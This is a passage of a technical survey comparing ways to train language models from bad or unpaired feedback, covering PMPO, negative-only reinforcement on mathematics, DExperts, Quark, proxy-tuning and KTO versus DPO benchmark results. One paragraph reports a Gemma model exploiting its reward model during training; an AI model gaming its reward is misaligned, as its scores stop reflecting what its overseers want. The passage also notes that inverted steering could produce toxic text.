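Labelling actions as bad helped far more here than labelling them as good, though Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The model had already learned the good actions by imitation, so labelling them as good added little. Only the bad labels cancelled the harm from copying failures. Similar results seem likely wherever a model has already learned from a mixture of good and bad material, as a language model trained on web text has.

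The language experiments trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 prompts from real conversations. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the top two were labelled good and the bottom two bad. Gemma learned from good or bad answers alone, but it learned fastest from both together, at a pace competitive with DPO. Learning from bad answers alone again required a sufficiently high KL weight.

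The version with both labels was also the quickest to exploit the reward model. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's, but this win rate dropped partway through training. The version had picked up a behaviour that the reward model rated more highly than GPT-4 did, so making better use of the labels didn't help where they were wrong.

This was an easy test of one-sided feedback. Ranking four answers to each prompt guarantees that half of them count as bad, so a single KL weight suits all prompts. The ranking also provides comparisons between answers, which a log of thumbs-down ratings doesn't contain.

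The KL term requires either the reference model's full next-token probabilities or a large amount of unlabelled data to estimate it from. Abdolmaleki and colleagues name this as a limitation, but it is minor for someone training an open-weight language model, who can compute the probabilities directly.

### Learning from failures alone

More recent work applies the idea to problems with checkable answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight solutions per problem from the current model. One version learned only from correct solutions and another only from wrong ones. Versions trained with PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each solution against others for the same problem, learned from both.

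The table gives the share of problems solved at least once in 1 attempt and in 256 attempts. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder exam.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME, 1 | AIME, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
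| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Learning from wrong solutions alone nearly matched the full algorithms on a single attempt and kept the model's solutions varied, which helps over many attempts. Learning from correct solutions alone made its solutions less varied, so it solved fewer MATH problems in 256 attempts than it had before training. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, since each of the exam's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points.

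Zhu and colleagues didn't need NPO's weight or a large KL term because the model wrote the bad examples itself. Once the model stops making a mistake, that mistake no longer appears in the training data. In effect, training lowers the total probability of wrong answers, which can't fall below zero. The update to a single token is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes unlikely.

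The result is less surprising given that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers add up to one, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for correct ones. With unlimited samples and tiny steps, training only on correct answers and training only on wrong ones would be identical. The differences in the table probably come from estimating the update with a few samples. Rewarding a correct solution lowers the probability of every solution the model didn't sample, including other correct ones. Penalising a wrong solution leaves more probability for those other correct solutions.

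None of this applies to a moderation log, because people wrote the comments, not the model, and the log doesn't shrink as the model improves. The approach could work if a toxicity classifier labelled the model's own continuations during training.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes much more broadly that bad examples are a better basis for training in general. It argues that errors are discrete and can be listed, whereas good answers vary endlessly with context, so once training has suppressed the errors, the remaining probability should lie mostly on good answers. This argument fits a short list of forbidden behaviours but not mathematics, where one final answer is correct and infinitely many are wrong. It also requires a model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Zhu and colleagues say that their method refines what a model knows and doesn't introduce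 new behaviour, and they tested it only on Qwen models with strong mathematical ability. *Via Negativa* cites D2O as another case of learning from bad examples alone, but D2O depended on instructions that improved its sampled answers.

The narrower claim that bad examples contain information that good ones lack has better support. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) studied multiple-choice questions with a model that scores answers by a likelihood ratio. During one phase of training, each wrong answer improved accuracy much more than a correct answer did under SFT. Plausible wrong answers helped most, and they are worth collecting because training on correct answers did little to make them less likely. These results may not carry over to text generation, because choosing among given answers is easier than writing one, and a model that only ranks options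 can't collapse into gibberish.

Language models can still collapse when bad examples outweigh good ones in training. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs with identical settings that gave wrong solutions more weight than correct ones. One stayed fairly stable, and the other collapsed after about 78 steps. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a similar failure in models trained with GRPO to search for information over several turns. Their outputs turned into mixtures of letters and symbols, then into endless repetition. Penalties had outweighed rewards for almost all of training, so the models kept moving away from well-written text that ended in a wrong answer.

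Zhu and colleagues' model may have avoided this problem because it already solved 63% of MATH problems on the first attempt, so failures were probably a minority of its outputs. When nearly every attempt fails, training penalises ordinary language as well as mistakes. A trainer can avoid these penalties altogether by using SFT to train a separate model on the bad examples and then steering away from that model's predictions, as DExperts does when it has only an "anti-expert".

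## DExperts and Quark: using labels without a preference loss

DExperts and Quark learn from bad examples by training a model to produce them. DExperts trains a separate model for this and steers away from it during generation. Quark trains one model to write more or less toxic text depending on a marker in front of the prompt, then always generates with the marker for the least toxic text. Both rely on SFT, so neither has to restrain gradient ascent. Neither needs a second answer to a prompt or a reference point.

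### Two small models and a subtraction

In *DExperts* (2021), Liu, Sap and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 on online comments that annotators had judged one at a time. The *anti-expert* learned from about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. The *expert* learned from about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They left out comments that some, but fewer than half, of the annotators had marked.

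A third model, the *base model*, writes the text, and its weights never change. At each step, all three models read the text so far and compute a logit, or score, for every token, which the softmax function turns into a probability. With $z$ for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the expert's and $z^-$ for the anti-expert's, DExperts samples the next token from

$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)\big) \;\propto\; P\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

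where $P$, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the three models' probabilities for that token. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and Liu, Sap and colleagues chose 2 for toxicity.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expert 0.9 and 0.1, and the anti-expert 0.5 and 0.5. The ratios of expert to anti-expert are 1.8 and 0.2, and their squares are 3.24 and 0.04. Multiplying the squares by the base probabilities gives 1.944 and 0.016, or about 0.99 and 0.01 after rescaling them to sum to 1.

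A token that has the same probability under both fine-tuned models has a ratio of 1, so its weight doesn't change. Ordinary words should usually have ratios close to 1, so DExperts mostly avoids NPO's penalty on harmless words. This only works if the expert and anti-expert were trained on the same kind of text. An expert trained on novels, for example, would differ from the anti-expert in much more than toxicity.

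A developer can change $\alpha$ between requests without retraining, whereas DPO fixes $\beta$ during training. A negative $\alpha$ would make the text more toxic, and Liu, Sap and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to do this.

### Limiting the candidates

The ratio is least reliable for rare tokens, because it divides one tiny probability by another. Suppose the example had a third token, with a probability of 0.0001 under the base model, 0.001 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. Its ratio would be 100 and the square 10,000, so its weight before rescaling would be 1. After rescaling, it would have about a third of the total probability, although the base model would almost never generate it.

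DExperts therefore removes unlikely tokens before it adds the difference. It keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the base model's probability and sets the logits of all others to minus infinity. The fine-tuned models can reorder these tokens but cannot add others. If every likely continuation is offensive, DExperts can only favour the least offensive one.

The formula uses only the base model's predictions, so it also works on a model available only through an API. Liu, Sap and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada this way, using GPT-2 models as the expert and anti-expert. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, so they reweighted those. Toxicity fell to about the same level as when they steered GPT-2.

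### Fewer labels, or only bad ones

In another test, Liu, Sap and colleagues cut the two training sets to 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 toxic comments and a similar number of harmless ones. Fine-tuning took about three minutes on one graphics card. Toxicity still fell to roughly the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, and more data reduced it further. A forum with its own rules could probably collect 650 removed comments fairly easily.

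A moderation log contains no harmless comments to train the expert on. For that case, the base model can double as the expert:

$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-\big)$$

In the two-token example, the probabilities are now 0.77 and 0.23 instead of 0.99 and 0.01. This variant still reduced toxicity more than all the earlier methods, but its text was less fluent and less varied. The likely reason is that the ratio now compares general web text with toxic comments, so it penalises anything typical of online comments, toxic or not.

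Using only the good labels worked much worse. On its own, the non-toxic expert wrote text only slightly less toxic than GPT-2's. This agrees with PMPO's block-stacking experiment, where labelling actions as bad helped far more than labelling them as good.

Examples labelled bad are less useful when the goal is to add something to the text, such as positive sentiment, than when it is to leave something out, such as toxicity. Avoiding gloomy words isn't enough to make a text cheerful. Liu, Sap and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 towards positive sentiment on prompts that it had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. With both an expert and an anti-expert, 36% of continuations were positive, compared with 4% with only a negative anti-expert, though the latter used a lower $\alpha$ (2 instead of 3.2).

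### The ratio as a reward

DPO's optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. In DExperts, the expert-to-anti-expert ratio takes the place of that factor. Bayes' rule shows which reward it represents. For a text $y$ after a prompt $x$,

$$\frac{P^+(y \mid x)}{P^-(y \mid x)} = \frac{p(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{p(\text{bad} \mid x, y)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{bad} \mid x)}{p(\text{good} \mid x)}$$

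The first factor on the right is the odds that the text is good. The second depends only on the prompt, so normalising the probabilities cancels it, just as it cancels a constant added to every reward in DPO. The reward is therefore the log-odds of a good label, and $\alpha$ corresponds to $1/\beta$.

Unpaired labels are enough to estimate this reward, because each model trains on only one of the two sets of text. But the ratio reflects every difference between the sets. If toxic comments mention a minority group more often than harmless ones do, the anti-expert will give the group's name a higher probability than the expert does, and DExperts will tend to avoid mentioning the group. BCO's first version had to correct for a similar mismatch between the prompts for outputs labelled good and those labelled bad.

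DExperts also avoids the partition function $Z(x)$. It rescales probabilities one token at a time, which requires a sum over some 50,000 tokens instead of over every possible output. The result only approximates DPO's optimum, which also weights each token by the quality of the texts that could follow it.

The fine-tuned models provide some of this foresight because they learned from whole comments. In an example from Liu, Sap and colleagues, the prompt is "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic model gives "her" a higher probability than "his" as the next word, although neither word is offensive on its own.

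### Quark: a marker for each level of reward

Quark (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) changes the model's own weights. It starts with a language model, a set of prompts and a program that scores outputs. In the toxicity experiments, these were GPT-2 large, 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the Perspective API, with scores reversed so that 1 means non-toxic.

The model first generates a continuation of each prompt, and the scorer rates it. Quark then sorts the continuations by score and divides them into five equal groups. Each group has its own *reward token*, a new vocabulary entry that goes in front of the prompt, from $r_1$ for the most toxic fifth to $r_5$ for the least toxic. The model trains on all five groups, then generates new continuations with $r_5$ in front of the prompts. Quark scores these, adds them to the pool, sorts the whole pool again and repeats the cycle.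 After training, the model always uses $r_5$ to generate text for users.

For a continuation $y$ from group $k$, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, r_k)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. The first term is SFT, and the second is a KL penalty in the same direction as PMPO's.

Quark computes this penalty exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary at each position. A common shortcut uses only the sampled token. If the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the exact divergence is 0.10. The shortcut gives −0.29 if the first token is sampled and 0.69 if the second is. In tests by Lu, Welleck and colleagues, the exact penalty made text more fluent than no penalty, while the shortcut made it less fluent.

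A toxic continuation follows $r_1$, and training makes it *more* likely in that context, so the model can learn what toxic text looks like without any loss term that pushes a probability towards zero. What it learns about $r_1$ affects the text it writes after $r_5$ only indirectly, through the weights that all five tokens share.

Repeating the cycle raises the standard. In a simplified case with one prompt, perfect learning and no KL penalty, the first round would teach the model to write like the best 20% of its original outputs. After adding as many of these new outputs to the pool as there were original ones, the top fifth of the pool would match the best 6.7% of the original outputs. After another round, it would match the best 2.9%.

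Training on the bad groups seems to help mainly by protecting the model's general ability to write, much as PMPO's KL term does, rather than by showing the model what to avoid. When Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained on the top group alone, toxicity fell even further, but the output became less varied, with the share of distinct two-word sequences dropping from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect that the model overfitted to the few continuations in the top group.

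A Quark model can also write toxic text if someone puts $r_1$ in front of the prompt. Lu, Welleck and colleagues suggest deleting the low-reward tokens before release, which they say reduces the risk without removing it. DExperts has a similar problem, because its anti-expert is a model built to write abuse.

### A scorer that stays available

Quark needs scores for outputs that the model generates during training, so a fixed log of labelled comments isn't enough. Lu, Welleck and colleagues ran 16 rounds of sampling. If each round covered all 85,000 prompts, as their algorithm specifies, they needed about 1.4 million scores.

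One of their tests shows how much the new scores matter. Maximum toxicity on validation prompts was 0.19 with the full method, but 0.29 when they drew every continuation from the original model instead of the model in training. Using a fixed log would, at best, resemble drawing only from the original model.

The scorer also has to stay the same throughout. Quark sorts old and new outputs together, so changing the scorer between rounds would mix scores from two scales in one pool. Perspective API has changed without notice. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that reclassified about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way.

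Repeating the experiment exactly is no longer practical. Lu, Welleck and colleagues needed a higher quota from Perspective's team, and Jigsaw stopped accepting quota requests in February 2026, ahead of the service's closure. A trainer with labelled comments could instead train a classifier on them and use it as the scorer. Unpaired labels would then be enough for Quark too, but the policy could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes over many rounds of training.

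### What each method requires

The table compares the two methods with PPLM and DPO. The generation times for PPLM and DExperts come from Liu, Sap and colleagues, who measured them for 20-token continuations on one graphics card.

| Method | Feedback | Access to the base model | Training | Generation time, relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Good and bad texts, for a classifier | Activations and gradients | One linear layer | About 270 times |
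| DExperts | Good and bad texts, or bad texts alone with weaker results | Next-token probabilities | Two small models, 3 to 16 GPU-hours in total | 2 to 3.6 times |
| Quark | A score for every new output during training | Weights | About 100 GPU-hours | About the same |
| DPO | Two answers to the same prompt, one preferred | Weights | 1,500 updates in Lee and colleagues' toxicity experiment | The same |

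The table understates the compute DPO needs, because it leaves out generating the pairs. Generating Lee and colleagues' 24,576 toxic continuations with PPLM would take about 170 GPU-hours at the speed Liu, Sap and colleagues measured (about 25 seconds per continuation), which is more than all of Quark's training. The real figure may differ a good deal, because Lee and colleagues used a smaller model but more PPLM updates per token.

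DExperts takes less time to train than Quark but more time to generate text. With large experts, it adds 0.24 seconds to each continuation. Ignoring differences in hardware, these delays add up to more than Quark's extra training time after roughly 1.3 million continuations. A busy service would reach that number quickly, but a research project might never reach it.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) reports a longer running time. In its replication, DExperts took 2.0 seconds per continuation, ten times as long as GPT-2 Small alone. Three models of equal size should take about three times as long as one, so inefficient code probably explains much of the difference.

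Good labels can also be scarce. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists modularity as a strength of expert steering but calls good multilingual experts a bottleneck. DPO, by contrast, needed only English preference pairs in Li and colleagues' multilingual tests.

### Later versions of both ideas

*Proxy-tuning* applies the DExperts formula to general training instead of reducing toxicity. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), Liu, Han and colleagues used the 7B chat version of Llama 2 as the expert and the untuned 7B model as the anti-expert, then added the difference between their logits to those of the untuned 70B model. The log of the ratio between the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities is the small model's log-ratio, so proxy-tuning in effect applies the small model's implicit reward to the large model. The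 models must share a vocabulary.

On average over five tests, this closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its own chat version. Proxy-tuning did better than the chat version on open-ended questions about common misconceptions, but closed only 53% of the gap on school mathematics. A small model seems to pass on style and caution more easily than skill at calculation. Liu, Han and colleagues also used proxy-tuning to update GPT-3.5's knowledge of recent events, although the API revealed only the model's five most likely tokens at each step.

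Proxy-tuning trains the small model alone and combines it with the large one only afterwards, so training doesn't correct for how the two interact. *CPT* (2024) removes this mismatch by including the frozen large model in the small model's training.

Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, had already combined the ideas of DExperts and Quark. They multiply the base model's probabilities by those of a small adapter and use Quark to train the adapter on the scores of the combined output. Running GPT-3 throughout training would have cost too much, so they trained the adapter with a smaller model in its place. Even an adapter trained only with GPT-2 worked well when attached to GPT-3.

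Other methods replace DExperts' two language models with a reward model, trained on individually labelled texts to predict the final label from an unfinished text. Reward-augmented decoding, the original version, runs the reward model once for every candidate token. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) describes a version that scores all the candidates in one pass and controls toxicity and sentiment about as well as the original.

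Korbak, Shi and colleagues moved Quark's markers into pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). A reward model scores the text, and the language model learns to predict tokens given those scores. Of the five objectives they tested, this one gave the best balance of good behaviour and ability, and it worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, each sentence or line gets a "good" or "bad" marker according to whether its score reaches a threshold. The reward model scores a fixed body of text, so this version doesn't need Quark's repeated sampling.

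Much of the recent work is in robotics. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, trained a robot policy on both successes and failures, with an extra input that marks each action as good or not. An action counts as good if it went better than a value function predicted for that situation. This baseline is more specific than Quark's, which compares each output with those for all prompts. The method more than doubled the amount of work the robots completed on some of the hardest tasks, which included making espresso.

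Their derivation connects Quark to DExperts. Written for text, with $\alpha$ for the strength of steering, the improved policy is

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, \text{good})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the model's output when the marker is "good", which is how Quark generates text. A higher $\alpha$ exaggerates the marker's effect, as DExperts exaggerates the difference between its two models. But here one model supplies both sides of the ratio, by running with and without the marker. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park et al., 2025) found that stronger steering of this kind reliably improved performance when a policy learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts.

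Robot policies like this one generate movements by a process that gives no convenient log-probability, so they can't use DPO's loss directly. Training with a marker doesn't require a log-probability. *ALIGN* (2026) continues this work by studying how to estimate the marker and how to feed it to the policy.

*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) comes closest to DExperts. When a person takes over from a robot, the method labels the person's correction good and the robot movement it replaces bad. One model learns from both, and at run time the system combines the model's "good" and "bad" predictions. Each correction starts from the same situation as the movement it replaces, so the data contain pairs, but the method trains on each movement separately with its own label.

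## Do pairs carry information that separate labels lose?

A preference pair records that the same reader, given the same prompt, liked one reply better than another. Splitting it into one good label and one bad label discards that comparison and keeps only approval of one text and disapproval of the other. Even so, KTO, which learns from separate labels, initially did as well as DPO or better on the same texts.

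### What a comparison cancels

Whether a worker clicks thumbs-up depends on more than the reply. Some requests are easy to satisfy, and some people approve of nearly everything. A simple model adds these influences together:

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \sigma(q + e + \ell)$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the reply, $e$ the ease of the prompt and $\ell$ the leniency of the rater. When one person compares replies A and B to the same prompt, $e$ and $\ell$ are the same for both replies and cancel, leaving $\sigma(q_A - q_B)$.

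Suppose A has a quality of 1, B has a quality of 0, and $e = 0$. A lenient colleague ($\ell = 2$) who sees only B has an 88% chance of approving it. A strict colleague ($\ell = -2$) who sees only A has a 27% chance of approving it. The worse reply is therefore about three times as likely to be approved. If either colleague had compared the two, they would have preferred A 73% of the time.

If raters' leniency is unrelated to what they rate, it only adds noise, which averages out with more data. Prompt difficulty is a bigger problem because it is tied to the content. If users give a thumbs-down to every reply about a lost parcel, whatever the model writes, training will make even good replies to those complaints less likely. The same can happen to justified refusals, which users often mark down. PIPA's prompt-specific reference point could correct for such differences, but it has to be estimated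 from the same ratings.

Labels would be less efficient than comparisons even if all raters were equally lenient and all prompts equally easy. Near even odds, a yes-or-no judgement gives an estimate of the quantity inside $\sigma$ with a variance of about 4. For a comparison, that quantity is the difference $q_A - q_B$. For a label, it is the quality of one reply, so labelling both replies once gives a variance of about 8 for the difference. Matching one comparison therefore takes four labels, which means reading four replies instead of two.

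Separate labels show whether a reply was acceptable at all, which comparisons don't. Comparisons also don't remove differences in taste. If one reader wants a short apology and another wants a detailed one, they will contradict each other however carefully someone arranges the pairs.

### The first tests of KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models (1.4B to 12B parameters) and three Llama models (7B, 13B and 30B) on a mixture of three preference datasets. They used the pairs for DPO and the same texts, as separate good and bad examples, for KTO. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with the answers that SFT would have used as targets.

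When SFT came first, KTO and DPO performed about equally at every size. Without SFT, KTO was better on all three Llama models, significantly at 7B and 30B, and there was no significant difference on Pythia. DPO models without SFT rambled and invented whole conversations, while the KTO models' answers stayed at about their usual length. Some of KTO's lead therefore comes from DPO models producing overlong outputs, which has little to do with how much information a pair contains.

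The same experiments included SLiC, which trains on pairs with a different loss function, and conditional SFT, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker in the text much as Quark does. Both fell significantly behind at 13B and above, even though SLiC had pairs, while offline PPO nearly matched DPO with crude +1 and −1 rewards. The loss function therefore seems to have mattered more than the form of the feedback.

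Ethayarajh and colleagues got their most striking result from a Mistral-7B derivative trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. To check whether KTO benefited from seeing both outputs in each pair, they also trained with KTO on only one output per prompt. The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including two not shown. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
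|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |

The 13.5-point lead on GSM8K is large, but its exact size is uncertain. Every GSM8K score in this experiment is a multiple of half a point, as it would be on a sample of 200 problems. If that was the sample, the margin of error on the lead is about ten points either way, and the gap between the two KTO runs is too small to distinguish from chance.

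DPO also raised the average by only 0.2 points, which is oddly little, so KTO beat a DPO run that had barely improved the model. All methods used DPO's customary learning rate, which should have handicapped KTO but may not have suited DPO on this model and dataset either. When Guo and colleagues searched over $\beta$, DPO more than doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score of a similar model.

On OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that people wrote and ranked, the gap was smaller. Mistral-7B's answers beat the dataset's answers in 52.5% of GPT-4's comparisons before training, 60.0% after DPO and 65.2% after KTO. KTO still reached 63.1% with only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. Each figure has a 90% interval of nearly four points either way, so these results don't clearly show a difference between KTO and DPO.

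In 214 comparisons for each model, human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a significant difference. The judges skipped questions that needed expertise, such as coding. GPT-4 agreed with the individual human verdicts on 68.7% of KTO's answers and 65.9% of DPO's. At these win rates, agreement by chance would be roughly 57% and 52%, so GPT-4 was a fairly poor substitute for people here.

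In the last of these tests, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the good examples and trained Llama-7B with KTO on the rest. To offset the imbalance, they gave each remaining good example a weight of 13.33. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. This is impressive as a test of imbalance, but the DPO model was easy to beat, because preference training gave virtually no gain over SFT in models of up to 7B. KTO can also fail when the imbalance is greater. With 99% of the good examples removed, Guo and colleagues' KTO model wrote strings of meaningless tokens.

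### Three explanations for KTO's results

KTO with one output per prompt did no worse than DPO, although it had less information by the earlier calculation. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer theoretical reasons for this.

KTO largely ignores extreme examples, because its update provably shrinks to zero as an output's log-ratio goes to plus or minus infinity. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output whose log-ratio is 60 below the reference point gets about 1% of the largest possible update. A 100-token answer reaches that level if the model gives each token 55% of the probability that the reference model gives it. This limits the harm from mislabelled examples, which DPO tends to weight most heavily.

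To keep KTO from underfitting correct examples that are hard to learn, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs.

They also prove a theorem about *human value*, which here means the logistic function of an answer's reward minus the reference point. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0 and the reference point is 0, their values are 0.73 and 0.50. Adding 3 to both rewards raises the values to 0.98 and 0.95, but the first answer still wins 73% of comparisons and the optimal policy stays the same. A perfect fit to people's preferences therefore doesn't show how much they value the model's answers.

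The proof holds the reference point fixed while the rewards rise. If the reference point were an average over answers to the same prompt, it would rise by the same amount and the values wouldn't change. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the theorem helps explain why human judges saw a wider gap between KTO and DPO than GPT-4 did. That seems doubtful, because the labels came from splitting pairs, so the winner counted as good whether it was excellent or merely less bad than its rival. Such labels carry no information about the constant that the theorem adds, though a thumbs-up given to an answer on its own could.

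The remaining theorem concerns people who disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of readers, more than half, prefer answer $y_a$ to $y_b$, and the rest prefer $y_b$. Minimising the DPO loss over both groups gives

$$\frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor on the right is about 58. If the reference model was more than 58 times as likely to write $y_b$ as $y_a$, the DPO policy still favours $y_b$, which only 40% of readers preferred. Ratios of this size are common between long answers, since an average difference of 4% per token compounds to roughly this ratio over 100 tokens.

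For KTO with equal weights, the loss on the same data is

$$\lambda\Big[1 + (2p-1)\big(\sigma(u_b) - \sigma(u_a)\big)\Big]$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are $\beta$ times each answer's log-ratio minus the reference point. This keeps falling as $u_a$ rises and $u_b$ falls, so the optimal policy writes only $y_a$.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the goal, since a majority of 51% is enough for KTO to drop the other answer entirely. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also present the theorem as evidence about intransitive feedback, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but the proof covers only two answers.

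The majority wins outright only because of the shape of KTO's curve, not because the labels are separate. With BCO's logarithmic loss and a fixed reference point, the optimum is at $\sigma(u_a) = p$ and $\sigma(u_b) = 1-p$. This squares the factor of 58 to about 3,300, which is still finite.

Based on this theory, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for feedback that is naturally good-or-bad, especially when one class is rare. They expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit. They attribute KTO's success in their own tests to noisy public datasets. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the amount of noise to check it.

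### Later comparisons

KTO's lead has mostly not held up. Jung and colleagues trained four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 3B to 8B parameters on UltraFeedback and Capybara, after SFT on the preferred answers. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test set, over three random seeds. KTO improved on SFT but generally scored lower than DPO. BCO scored about the same as DPO, and its higher scores on the 7B and 8B models weren't significantly different from DPO's.

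The low learning rate that Jung and colleagues used for KTO can't fully explain the reversal, because KTO still won when Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it at DPO's rate. Doing SFT first may matter more, since DPO also caught up with KTO in the original tests after SFT.

Liu and colleagues surveyed direct preference optimisation, with no method of their own to promote, and compared the two on four starting models. The two base models went through SFT on UltraChat, then trained on UltraFeedback's pairs. The two instruct models, which had already learned to follow instructions, trained on new pairs made from their own answers. The average covers six benchmarks, including MATH.

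| Starting model | Average: before | DPO | KTO | MATH: before | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 25.4 | 26.8 | 28.6 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 31.9 | 33.9 | 34.8 | 15.3 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 34.9 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 10.9 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 38.6 | 38.2 | 37.3 | 26.9 | 25.8 | 26.3 |

KTO's advantage in mathematics reappears in the first row, which closely repeats the original experiment with a Mistral model, UltraChat and UltraFeedback. But nearly half of that gap exists because DPO left the model worse at MATH than it was before DPO training. On Llama 3, the advantage shrinks to 0.8 points for the base model and 0.5 for the instruct model. Both methods also lowered the instruct models' averages, so those rows reflect harm to existing abilities as much as success in teaching preferences.

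Results in papers on rival methods are also mixed. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, neither DPO nor KTO led on every test, and in the SSPO experiments, KTO had a clear lead only on Llama 3.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that, among the methods in its main comparison that use a reference model, as DPO and KTO do, GSM8K scores were within 0.7 points of one another at 0.5B parameters and within 1.2 points at 1.5B. KTO's score at 1.5B, 51.15%, had a standard deviation of 1.77 points across random seeds, which is larger than either gap. Model size made a difference of about 50 points, and the broad choice of training approach made a difference of about 10. The paper concludes that developers can safely use plain DPO and should invest in better data.

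Some losses did matter, so that conclusion goes a little too far. SimPO, which has no reference model, scored 38.67% on GSM8K with a 1.5B-parameter model, more than 12 points below KTO. On a second task the two were within 0.1 points, so even this gap depended on the test. The differences between DPO and KTO, though, are small enough that tuning can decide which scores higher.

Few of these comparisons tuned both methods equally well. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three settings for KTO ($\beta$ and the two class weights) and describes tuning as unavoidable and often resource-intensive. Plain DPO has only $\beta$, and both methods also depend on the learning rate. Using the same learning rate for both favours whichever method it suits better. A better test would give each method the same number of trial runs. It would also use larger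 and newer models, since most of this evidence comes from models of 8B parameters or fewer, released in 2023 and 2024.

### Labels that did not come from pairs

Nearly all these experiments made their labels by splitting pairs, which avoids the problems of real clicks. Each prompt contributes one good label and one bad one, so both classes have the same mix of easy and hard prompts and of lenient and strict raters.

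Keeping only one output per prompt doesn't remove this protection. Someone still judged that output against a rival before the pair was split, and a random choice between the two is as likely to keep the good answer to a hard prompt as the bad one. Discarding 90% of the good examples at random doesn't make the labels depend on the prompts either. These tests show that the KTO *loss* can do without the rival answer, but not that a click from someone who never saw a rival is as informative as a label taken from a comparison.

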